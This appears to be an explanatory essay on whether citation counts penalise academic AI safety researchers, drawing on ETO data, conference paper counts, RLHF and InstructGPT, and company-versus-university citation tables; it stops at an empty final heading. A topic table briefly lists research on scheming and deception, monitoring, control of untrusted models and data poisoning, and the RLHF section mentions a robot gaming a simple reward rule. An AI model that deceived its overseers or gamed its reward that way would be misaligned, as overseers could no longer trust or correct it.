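# Do citation counts put academic AI safety researchers at a disadvantage?

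## The claim and the measures behind it

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. Universities, AI companies and non-profit organisations all do this research. University researchers depend on other academics for doctoral places, postdoctoral jobs, grants and tenure (a permanent post), and those academics can consider how often later papers cite a candidate's work. Many people who want more safety research worry that safety papers get too few citations, and that working on safety therefore harms an academic's career.

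### What proponents of the claim argue

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, described between 100 and 200 conversations he had as a student in Tübingen, mostly with doctoral students. He wrote that academics need publications to earn a doctorate and more of them to get a good postdoctoral job, ideally papers that appear in high-status venues and "collect lots of citations". The people he met often disliked this system but took it as given. They saw a move into safety as a career risk because they knew that the academic safety community was small and that others often considered it "not serious" or "too abstract". Even those who agreed with him that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on, and many preferred to reframe their existing topic to sound more like safety.

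Hobbhahn's account is good evidence of what doctoral students feared in 2022, but weaker evidence that the fear was justified, because he had no career histories and had spoken with only a few professors, the people who do the hiring. It also does not separate the effects of publishing, the prestige of venues, citations and the reputation of the subject.

In a comment under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that because academics have to publish papers, they work on what current machine-learning systems allow and neglect uncertain longer-term work. The commenter added that academics "goodhart" on subproblems that do not take long to solve, a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The commenter did not mention citations, but the argument plausibly extends to them, because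 a paper on an abstract question that few others study has few people to cite it.

The post itself defends universities. Its author thinks that publishing forces researchers to produce concrete solutions to concrete problems. The author replied to the commenter that a little goodharting would be better than a field that can't measure much of its progress.

People worried about AI risk hold both a strong and a milder view of academic incentives. On the strong view, anyone who attempts responsible and valuable work loses out on funding and tenure and eventually leaves. On the milder view, money and attention in universities follow good research only loosely, so many academics drift into pointless projects, but those with the right skills and some stubbornness can still do valuable work and succeed. Krueger (2021) takes the milder view in *AI x-risk reduction*. He took a tenure-track job at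 Cambridge to work on existential risk from AI, citing the security of tenure, the freedom to speak out, and the number of people he could train. His quick estimate was roughly ten new researchers in five years, against about three in industry. However, he already had the offer, and a reader pointed out how hard such offers are to get. His case shows that the route exists but is little evidence of how many people fail on it.

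### Three links that can each fail

The claim is that academic AI safety researchers face a citation penalty, meaning evaluators rate them lower than comparable researchers on other topics because their citations are fewer or do not count. For this penalty to exist, safety work must receive fewer citations, evaluators must rely on the counts, and careers must suffer as a result.

Only a count can show whether safety work receives fewer citations, and the result could go either way. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the number of safety papers accepted at the AI conferences in its sample rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Each of these papers can cite other safety work, so a safety paper now has many more potential citers than it did in 2020.

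Citation counts miss some safety work, though. Hobbhahn, by then head of the safety non-profit Apollo Research, complained in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Some researchers publish first, or only, on the online forum LessWrong. Citation databases mostly index papers, so even an influential forum post may add little or nothing to its author's citation count.

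Evaluators might not rely on citation counts. A hiring committee can read the papers, ask for letters of recommendation or look at which conferences accepted the work, and separate evidence is needed to show what committees do in practice. If evaluators care about acceptance at well-known conferences, safety researchers do not seem to be shut out, since 97.1% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* appeared at mainstream venues and the rest at three AI ethics venues. That figure covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many safety submissions reviewers rejected. A contributor to the forum thread *how to get more academics enthusiastic about doing ai safety*, who admitted to not knowing much about how academia works, thought the obstacle was getting academics interested rather than publishing technical safety work at conferences.

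The last part of the claim is the effect on careers. A committee might notice a low count and hire the candidate anyway, for instance because the department needs someone to supervise students in a popular subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Careers might also suffer for reasons unrelated to citations. In the same article, Krueger recalled that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment, the part of safety concerned with making AI act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe". If a committee rejects a candidate because it finds the subject cranky, another five hundred citations might not have helped. So even solid evidence that safety researchers fare worse would not show that citation counts were the cause.

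### Steering inside the field

Citations could also push researchers towards some safety topics and away from others, without leaving safety as a whole worse off. The comment about goodharting and Hobbhahn's practical advice both fit this reading better than they fit a penalty on safety work. Hobbhahn suggested reward design to people he met who worked on reinforcement learning, and interpretability (the study of how a network arrives at its outputs) to those who worked on neural networks, because those were the parts of safety nearest to work they could already publish. Another reply to *The role of academia in AI Safety* said it is easier to work on "proxy gaming", where a system scores well on a stand-in for the real goal, than on "value clarification".

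But the same drift can have other causes. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that most safety researchers now work on what is easy. He illustrated this with two invented newcomers on short grants or training programmes. Alice spends months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for another area. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets "toy but tangible outputs", feels that he is making progress, and keeps getting funded.

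Wentworth's explanation for the drift does not involve citation counts or tenure committees. He put most of the blame on recruitment through student effective altruism clubs. If he is right, much of the drift would remain even if universities stopped looking at citations. One reviewer of his essay also rejected the diagnosis, arguing that much of what he calls streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems.

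Detecting a penalty on safety requires comparing safety researchers with similar researchers outside the field, while detecting steering requires comparing safety topics with each other. Steering could be strong even if safety researchers did better on average than their peers.

### The measures

Two hypothetical researchers have each written eight papers. Researcher A's papers have 3000, 400, 60, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0 citations, and researcher B's have 40 each.

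| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 3,482 | 320 |
| Mean per paper | 435 | 40 |
| Median per paper | 9 | 40 |
| h-index | 5 | 8 |

*Total citations* is the sum across all papers, and A has more than ten times as many as B. The *mean* is that sum divided by the number of papers. The *median* is the middle value when the papers are ranked by citations. With eight papers, it is halfway between the fourth and fifth values, which are 12 and 6 for A, so A's median is 9.

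The gap between A's mean and median comes almost entirely from one paper with 3000 citations. Without it, the mean falls from 435 to 69, while the median falls only from 9 to 6. Citations in machine learning are similarly very uneven, with a few papers receiving a large share. Safety papers can therefore have a high average even if hardly anyone cites the typical one.

The *h-index* is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A's fifth most cited paper has 6 citations and the sixth has 3, so A's h-index is 5. It would still be 5 if A's most cited paper had 5 citations instead of 3000. All eight of B's papers have at least 8 citations, so B's h-index is 8 and cannot rise unless B writes a ninth paper. A committee that sorts candidates by total citations prefers A, while one that sorts by h-index prefers B.

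*Field-normalised citation impact* is a paper's citations divided by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A score of 1 is average. Suppose a paper on the philosophy of alignment has 12 citations, and comparable papers average 30 in machine learning and 3 in philosophy (all invented figures). The paper would score 0.4 if classified as machine learning and 4 if classified as philosophy. Much safety work lies between established fields, so its score depends heavily on how it is classified.

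The field average that a paper's citations are divided by is also a mean, so uneven citation counts skew it in the same way. If A's eight papers were a field's entire output for one year, seven of them would score below 1.

*Fractional counting* divides a paper's citations among its authors or institutions in proportion to their share of the authorship. Suppose the paper with 3,000 citations had 30 authors, 27 at a company and 3 at a university. Under full counting, each author and each institution gets all 3,000. Under fractional counting, the company gets 2,700, the university 300 and each author 100. If A wrote the paper with 400 citations with one colleague, A gets 200 citations for it, twice as many as for the paper with 3,000. Full counting benefits junior members of large teams, and the number of citations credited to universities depends on which method is used.

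### Compared with whom?

Whether 300 citations is a lot for a researcher depends on who they are compared with, so the choice of comparison group can make a citation penalty appear or disappear.

The year matters because papers need time to collect citations. Safety has grown so fast that a safety paper picked at random is probably recent, and an average over all years will make safety look worse than a comparison of papers from the same year. The growth can also raise the counts of older papers, since thousands of later papers could cite the few from 2020. The field matters, as the philosophy example shows. Career stage matters because totals and h-indices never fall, so a professor of twenty years will usually score higher on both than a postdoctoral researcher of three, whatever they study.

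Citation counts also differ by employer. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the major US universities in its sample. The companies' lead is not limited to safety, since Google DeepMind also has more citations for general generative AI research than the top four academic institutions combined. The fair comparison for an academic safety researcher is with another academic of the same age and field who chose a different topic, because candidates for professorships don't usually compete with whole companies.

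Even this comparison is imperfect, because people choose their topics. If unusually able students go into safety, their citation counts may look normal when they would have been excellent in another field, which will hide the penalty. There will seem to be a penalty where none exists if weaker students go in.

### Broad and narrow safety

The last choice is what to count as AI safety research. The broad definition includes all work on making AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects, including robustness, explainability and bias. The narrow definition includes only work aimed at misaligned or catastrophically dangerous advanced AI. Hobbhahn repeatedly found that academics took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI when he meant alignment.

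In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argued that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This broad definition includes research on bias, privacy and misinformation. They argued that many safety researchers would accept it if asked, yet treat these topics as marginal. They also thought the boundary matters in practice because a discipline's limits affect who counts as an expert and how people set the norms for evaluating research.

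Citation figures also depend on which papers count as AI safety. Including explainability brings in SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's predictions. A participant in the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety* named both as major advances made inside universities. Someone who includes such work may well find that academics in AI safety are cited very heavily. Abstract work on future AI forms a much smaller and younger literature, with fewer potential citers. Someone who counts only that work may find the opposite, and both could be right about the papers they counted.

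The size of the field also depends on how broadly safety is defined. *Whose Safety?* separately counts 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 AI ethics papers for 2025, and a broad definition would include much of the second group. The two groups don't mix much. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 5% of them were responsible for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. An average over both literatures could easily be unrepresentative of either.

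## Average citations for AI safety papers as a whole

The most direct evidence on how often safety research is cited comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO maintains the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, and publishes figures from it by topic in an online tool, the Research Almanac. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that safety articles from 2017 to 2022 averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported averages of 28 and 16 for articles from 2018 to 2023.

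Safety articles therefore had about twice as many citations as AI articles in the earlier period and 75% more in the later one. Taken at face value, these figures contradict the claim that safety work attracts too few citations.

ETO has since extended the Almanac to 2019–2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new worldwide citation average for safety papers, but ETO now publishes tables of average citations by country and by organisation. The country shares in those tables imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, roughly 3% of all AI research, compared with about 2% in ETO's two earlier reports.

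### Which papers ETO counted

ETO defines AI safety broadly, as research on making sure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. That covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and alignment with human values. It can also cover user training and human-computer interaction. When ETO searched for prominent, fast-growing clusters of AI safety research, it found data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and out-of-distribution detection (noticing that an input is unlike the training data). These clusters include little work on misaligned superintelligence.

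There are too many AI articles to check each one against the definition by hand, so ETO trained a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles and agreed with the original label 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules for guessing the label, most of which looked for particular words in the title or abstract, or for particular venues and publication years. It kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles the rule marked as safety really were. ETO used the rules to give rough labels to thousands of articles that no one had read, trained a statistical model on those labels, and ran the model on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

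ETO tested its classifier on articles that its staff had labelled by hand. The staff agreed with 73.1% of the classifier's safety labels, and the classifier found 79.8% of the articles they had labelled as safety. So more than a quarter of ETO's "safety" articles may be about something else.

These mistakes probably don't explain the gap between 28 and 16. If genuine safety articles averaged only 16 citations, the same as AI articles in general, the wrongly included ones would need to average about 61 to bring the overall figure up to 28, and there is no obvious reason why mislabelled articles would be cited that much. If the mislabelled articles instead average 16 citations, the genuine safety articles average about 32. The classifier may be less precise on the whole database than in the test, because ETO drew some of its hand-marked articles from safety-related conferences and workshops,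 where safety articles are more common. But even if only half the articles were really about safety, the other half would have to average 40 citations to explain the gap.

The articles that ETO's definition leaves out are a bigger problem for using the average to settle the question about careers. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, studies of the research field itself, and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics requires. It considers public-policy research less likely to qualify, even when the research discusses AI safety, and treats articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work the same way. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government would not count, because ETO includes only the direct effects of a deployed system. ETO also tells its annotators to leave out articles whose argument or relevance to AI is unclear.

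These exclusions leave out much conceptual alignment and governance research, the kinds of safety work that people say suffer most. The average of 28 is therefore good evidence about robustness, explainability and fairness, but very weak evidence about the philosophy of alignment or AI policy.

Some of the excluded papers may be highly cited, because later papers often cite research agendas to explain why their problem matters. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the paper that defined a technical agenda for the field. The exclusion is also incomplete. ETO's definition covers governance measures that affect how a deployed system behaves, and a classifier that relies heavily on keywords will let in some papers that a careful reader would have removed.

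### Whether famous papers explain the gap

ETO's reports give only means, which a few famous papers can pull up, but the Almanac allows a rough check for American authors.

In ETO's 2019–2024 figures, 11,829 safety articles have at least one author at an American organisation, and they average 48.1 citations. Another table on the same page lists only 1,643 American articles, with an average of 235.3. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac describes a switch that limits the data to the 10% of articles in each year with the most citations, which could explain the difference. The article counts fit this explanation, since American authors have 30% of the articles in the shorter table, which implies about 5,500 worldwide, or just under 10% of the 56,000 implied by the full table.

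Multiplying the number of articles by their average citations gives about 569,000 citations for all the American safety articles and about 387,000 for the 1,643 in the top group. So 14% of the articles received 68% of the citations. The other 10,186 received about 182,000, an average of 17.9 each.

Any field would look uneven on this test, so the result needs a comparison. ETO publishes the same tables for AI as a whole.

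| Articles with an American author, 2019–2024 | AI safety | All AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 11,829 | 261,681 |
| Mean citations | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| Articles in the worldwide top 10% for the topic | 1,643 | 43,026 |
| Mean citations of those articles | 235.3 | 152.6 |
| Their share of all the American citations | 68% | 74% |
| Mean citations of the remaining articles | 17.9 | 10.5 |

The last two rows, calculated from the others, show that American AI research as a whole is slightly more top-heavy than American safety research. Without the top group, safety's lead in average citations grows from 42% to about 70%, so the most famous papers don't explain its lead.

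This comparison slightly favors safety, because excluding the top group removes 16.4% of the American AI articles but only 13.9% of the safety articles. The 17.9 figure is a mean, and citations among the remaining papers are almost certainly uneven too, so the typical American safety paper probably has fewer than 18 citations.

Researchers could now calculate the median citation count for AI safety papers. ETO's *Documentation* for a companion dataset says that ETO also provides its safety labels for OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. Researchers could use those labels to compare safety papers with other AI papers from the same year, which would be a much better test than any of the published averages.

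### Where the authors work

Part of the worldwide citation gap between safety and AI articles comes from geography. American authors contributed to 21% of safety articles in 2019–2024 but only 14% of AI articles, while Indian authors contributed to 4% and 10%. Indian AI articles average 11.4 citations, compared with 33.9 for American ones. Safety research would have a higher average than AI even if nobody preferred to cite it, because a larger share of it comes from countries whose papers attract more citations on any topic.

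Comparing authors within the same country removes much of this effect. Nine countries appear in both of ETO's lists of the ten most productive countries, and in all nine the safety articles average more citations. The lead ranges from 11% in the United Kingdom (37.8 against 34.2) to 94% in Japan (26.9 against 13.9), and is 59% in China. Only Japan's lead exceeds the 75% in ETO's last worldwide comparison, although that comparison covered slightly earlier years.

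The difference also varies by institution. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, safety articles average 56.5 citations, only 8% more than the 52.4 for all AI articles. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the averages are 50.9 and 35.1. Among companies, the average for safety articles is well above that for all AI articles at Alibaba (77.9 against 62.3) but far below it at Meta (70.5 against 112.2).

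These comparisons matter because the average AI article is an odd benchmark for an academic career. The average includes, for example, 1,834 articles from the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, with an average of 10.4 citations. About a tenth of AI research concerns medical uses. A candidate for a professorship in machine learning competes with people from strong departments, whose papers are cited much more than average. Compared with those people, the advantage of working on safety could be much smaller than ETO's worldwide figures suggest, and at some institutions it may be close to nothing. But none of the nine countries shows a disadvantage.

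### The age of the papers

Age works in the opposite direction, since a fast-growing field has younger papers. ETO estimated that safety output grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. Suppose that every paper in two fields collects six citations a year, and that someone counts them at the end of 2024. If one field published the same number of papers every year from 2018 to 2023, its papers would average 21 citations. If the other grew by 312% at a steady rate over the same period, its papers would average about 16, even though papers of the same age are cited equally in both fields.

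AI as a whole has grown too, so the distortion is smaller. According to ETO, American authors' output grew by 66% in safety and 35% in AI between 2019 and 2024. If the growth was steady, the average American safety paper is only about six weeks younger than the average American AI paper. In China, where safety grew by 365% and AI by 119%, the difference is nearly five months. Adjusting for age would therefore increase safety's lead slightly in the United States and more noticeably in China.

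Age may also help explain why ETO's worldwide average for safety fell from 33 to 28 while the average for AI stayed at 16. The later period dropped 2017 and added 2023, when ETO saw an especially large jump in safety research, and its total for safety rose from about 30,000 articles to about 45,000. If only the dates had changed, at least a third of the later set would have come from 2023, the newest year. But ETO updates its database continually, and the American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% between the two reports, which is hard to explain by one year's papers. Some of the fall in average citations may come from changes to the data.

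### How much safety work the top conferences accept

Evaluators in machine learning also look at where a researcher publishes. The most prestigious venues are conferences, above all ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers that these three accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, before NeurIPS had taken place).

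The rise from 0.5% to 6.4% in *Whose Safety?* looks different from the LessWrong post's mainly because it covers 2020 to 2025. The two counts are very close in the years they share, and both give 1.5% for 2023. The LessWrong post has 4.2% for 2024 and 6.1% for 2025, while *Whose Safety?* has 4.0% and 6.4%. Across 2020 to 2025, safety papers made up 3.2% of accepted papers in one count and 3.1% in the other.

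The remaining differences come from the choice of conferences and the rules for sorting papers. *Whose Safety?* covers ten venues, adding a general AI conference, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. It also applied a stricter test. A language model first flagged 3,172 papers as possible safety work, keeping any doubtful ones, and a longer analysis then removed 990 in which safety was only a side issue. Judging how central safety was to a paper was the least reliable part of the method. When the study repeated the process with another company's model, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but agreement corrected for chance was only moderate, at 0.46, where 1 is perfect. One of the study's two authors then read the 34 papers in dispute at this step and agreed with the original model on 29.

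The match between the two counts is a little less reassuring than it looks, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Both used DeepSeek models, both used only titles and abstracts, and their four classes are almost identical. Still, the counts show that safety papers, fairly narrowly defined, went from rare at these conferences to a sizeable minority within about three years.

The newcomers are mostly people without ties to the established safety community. The LessWrong post checked each safety paper for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. These counts are lower bounds, but the post estimates that it missed only around 10% of affiliations. Many newcomers could have chosen other topics, which is some evidence that they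 did not expect safety work to hurt them. This evidence is indirect, because people also follow funding and fashion, and some may have relabelled existing work as safety research.

### What a broader definition changes

*Mind the Gap!* used a wider definition. It searched conference papers for keywords and had a language model check the matches, which gave 2,874 papers on safety alone and another 609 that mixed safety with ethics. *Whose Safety?* found 1,882 of the safety papers in its own data, but its classifier had put only 27.3% of them in the safety class. It had put 31.0% in reliability and explainability, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics.

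So about three-quarters of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* counted as safety were something else by the definition in *Whose Safety?* The papers in the reliability class are there because *Mind the Gap!* counts robustness, uncertainty and explainability as safety, while *Whose Safety?* mostly keeps them separate. Those in the general machine learning class used safety vocabulary in a different sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

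ETO's definition is closer to the wide one. If a quarter of its safety articles were safety work in the narrow sense, those articles could average 8 citations, half the figure for AI as a whole. The rest would then have to average only about 35 to give the published 28. The quarter comes from a different set of papers, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. Still, it shows that ETO's average is compatible with a severe shortage of citations for work on misaligned or catastrophically dangerous AI, and equally compatible with that work being cited more than other safety work.

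### Which safety topics get in

The LessWrong post also sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. *Whose Safety?* used most of the same topics, so the two can be compared. The *Whose Safety?* column omits 104 papers on auditing and on tests for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour, two topics that the LessWrong post did not have.

| Topic | What the papers study | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
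|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a network arrives at its outputs | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training models to act as people intend | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Protections against harmful use or outputs | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
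| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests of abilities that could cause serious harm | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when several AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead the people overseeing them | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of idealised reasoning and goal-directed agents | 27 | 37 |
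| Policy and governance | Laws, institutions and rules for AI | 26 | 21 |
| Five smaller topics together | Control of untrusted models, forecasting, deliberately flawed test models, biological risk, AI welfare | 27 | 13 |

Six topics account for 89% of the papers in the LessWrong count. Of the 2,328 papers, 27 are on agent foundations and 26 are on policy and governance, a little over 1% each. The columns differ most on adversarial robustness. *Whose Safety?* counts it as safety research only when it involves language models or AI agents, and treats work on fooling image classifiers as reliability research.

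In *Whose Safety?*, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. That works out to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the topic's share fell because the rest of the field grew much faster.

These figures measure acceptance, not citations, and a topic can do well on one and badly on the other. A single governance paper might attract more citations than fifty interpretability papers. The two are still plausibly connected, because researchers mostly cite work close to their own. An interpretability paper at these conferences had more than 650 others on its topic that might cite it, whereas an agent foundations paper had 26. If citations follow topics in this way, the growth of safety research will have helped researchers in interpretability or red-teaming much more than those working on the theory of agents.

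A small number of accepted papers also does not show that reviewers are hostile. Neither count includes workshop papers, preprints, reports or forum posts, which the LessWrong post says make up a large part of safety research, and *Whose Safety?* also leaves out journals. Governance researchers can publish in law and policy journals, and someone working on agent foundations may never have submitted to NeurIPS. No one has published submission counts by topic, which would help show whether safety papers are being rejected or not submitted.

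## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and who gets the citations

Alignment training was among the three largest safety topics in both counts of conference papers. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. RLHF started as a response to a safety problem and is now a routine part of building chatbots. Its most famous papers have thousands of citations, so they are the obvious counterexample to the claim that safety work attracts too few. But employees of AI companies wrote the two papers that established the method, so the papers' success may be poor evidence about academics.

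### From simulated robots to chatbots

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to score higher. Many goals are hard to write as a rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, and might learn to satisfy a simple rule without doing what its owner wanted. They linked this problem to concerns about a mismatch between human values and the goals of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two prominent writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Their motive therefore fits even the narrow definition of safety research.

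Their solution was to learn the reward function from people's choices. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The system acts in a game or simulation, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards behaviour with a higher predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

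The reward model scores each clip and estimates the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B as exp(A's score) / [exp(A's score) + exp(B's score)]. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73%. If the person keeps choosing B, training lowers A's score relative to B's.

The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, although people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, who had tried it on much simpler tasks in 2012 and 2014.

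In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and called the result InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that imitated the examples.

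Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come from the prompt (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. The InstructGPT team called a model aligned if it was helpful, truthful and harmless. They cautioned that the method had aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general.

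### Why so many papers cite InstructGPT

According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues) had about 13,000 citations in spring 2025, probably in Google Scholar, the study's usual source for counts. More recent figures are less reliable. One website listed 4,260 citations in April 2026, in what looks like a copy of an OpenAlex record, and another listed 19,484 in May 2026 without naming a database. The paper can't have gained 15,000 citations in about six weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences between the databases. Anyone quoting either figure should first check it in the database itself.

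The InstructGPT paper is an outlier in any database. It ranked first among NeurIPS 2022 papers in Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2022 Paper* (2026), part of a commercial ranking series. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers on language model safety averaged 47.8 citations if they did not introduce a benchmark and 30.6 if they did. Even the lowest count for InstructGPT is about ninety times the higher average. The counts may come from different databases, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful.

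Most researchers who cite InstructGPT probably do so because RLHF makes language models more useful. The prompts in the experiments came mainly from customers of OpenAI's commercial service, and the main measure of success was whether people preferred the answers. Anyone building a chatbot wants answers that people prefer, whatever they think about the dangers of advanced AI. This is an inference from what the method does, and sorting a sample of the citing papers by purpose could test it.

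If this explanation is right, the paper's potential citers include almost everyone who trains language models, far more than for a paper about preventing future systems from deceiving their overseers. Its citations then mostly reflect the method's usefulness, and safety research benefits because the same method served both aims.

All 20 authors did the work at OpenAI, so no university gets any share of the citations under either full or fractional counting.

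### Citations at companies and universities

Companies' large lead in citations extends beyond InstructGPT to generative AI as a whole. Four researchers led by Ilan Strauss, of the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Each paper had an author at one of five companies or six American universities. The researchers counted 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

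The team used fractional counting for papers as well as citations. The table covers all the generative AI research, including safety.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **All five companies** | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
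| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **All six universities** | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The average company paper has three and a half times as many citations as the average university paper. The gap varies widely between institutions. For example, Microsoft averages 32 citations per paper and the University of Washington averages 30. The gap also depends partly on what each institution publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 60 papers each, after adjusting for authorship, while Stanford has 828, including work by many separate groups of students.

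Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more safety citations than every university. Anthropic does because it concentrates on safety, even though it has fewer citations for generative AI as a whole than every university except New York University. The universities still publish more safety papers in total, 438 to the companies' 255 after adjusting for authorship. Safety makes up about 12% of the universities' output and 16% of the companies'.

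A doctoral student who helps write a famous company paper is credited with all of its citations on Google Scholar. But the team found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, so few students seem to benefit this way.

### Whether companies just choose better topics

Companies might have higher averages because they work on more popular topics. The team tested this with a logistic regression that estimated the probability of a paper being among the top 1% by citations, based on whether a company or a university produced it and which of eight safety categories it belonged to, if any. The regression also allowed the companies' advantage to differ between categories.

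The estimated probability of reaching the top 1% was at most about 2% for university papers and up to about 9% for company papers. The team called this a 4.5-fold increase in the odds, but 4.5 is the ratio of the probabilities, and the odds rise slightly more. Topic alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the companies' lead.

The estimates for particular safety topics must be unreliable, though. The top 1% of 9,439 papers is about 94 papers, and about a dozen of those would be safety papers if they reached the top 1% in proportion to their numbers. That dozen would be spread over eight categories and two kinds of institution. The regression also leaves out the year of publication and the number of authors. The year may matter because Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and its older papers have had longer to collect citations.

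The data have other gaps, most of which hide company citations:

- InstructGPT is missing. The dataset contains only an earlier version of the paper, without citations. Adding 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480 and the average for all five companies from 78 to 87. This one paper had more citations than MIT's 607 papers combined.
- OpenAlex, the database behind most of the sample, has no papers from Anthropic. The team collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites but did not do the same for Meta.
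- The search required a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, which would exclude most theoretical work on idealised agents.
- Software matched papers to Google Scholar entries by title, and 43 papers still had no citation count. The regression replaced missing values with zeros.

With complete data, the gap between companies and universities would probably be wider. The six universities are also among the strongest in the field, so academics elsewhere may well have fewer citations than these averages.

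### A lead that is not about safety

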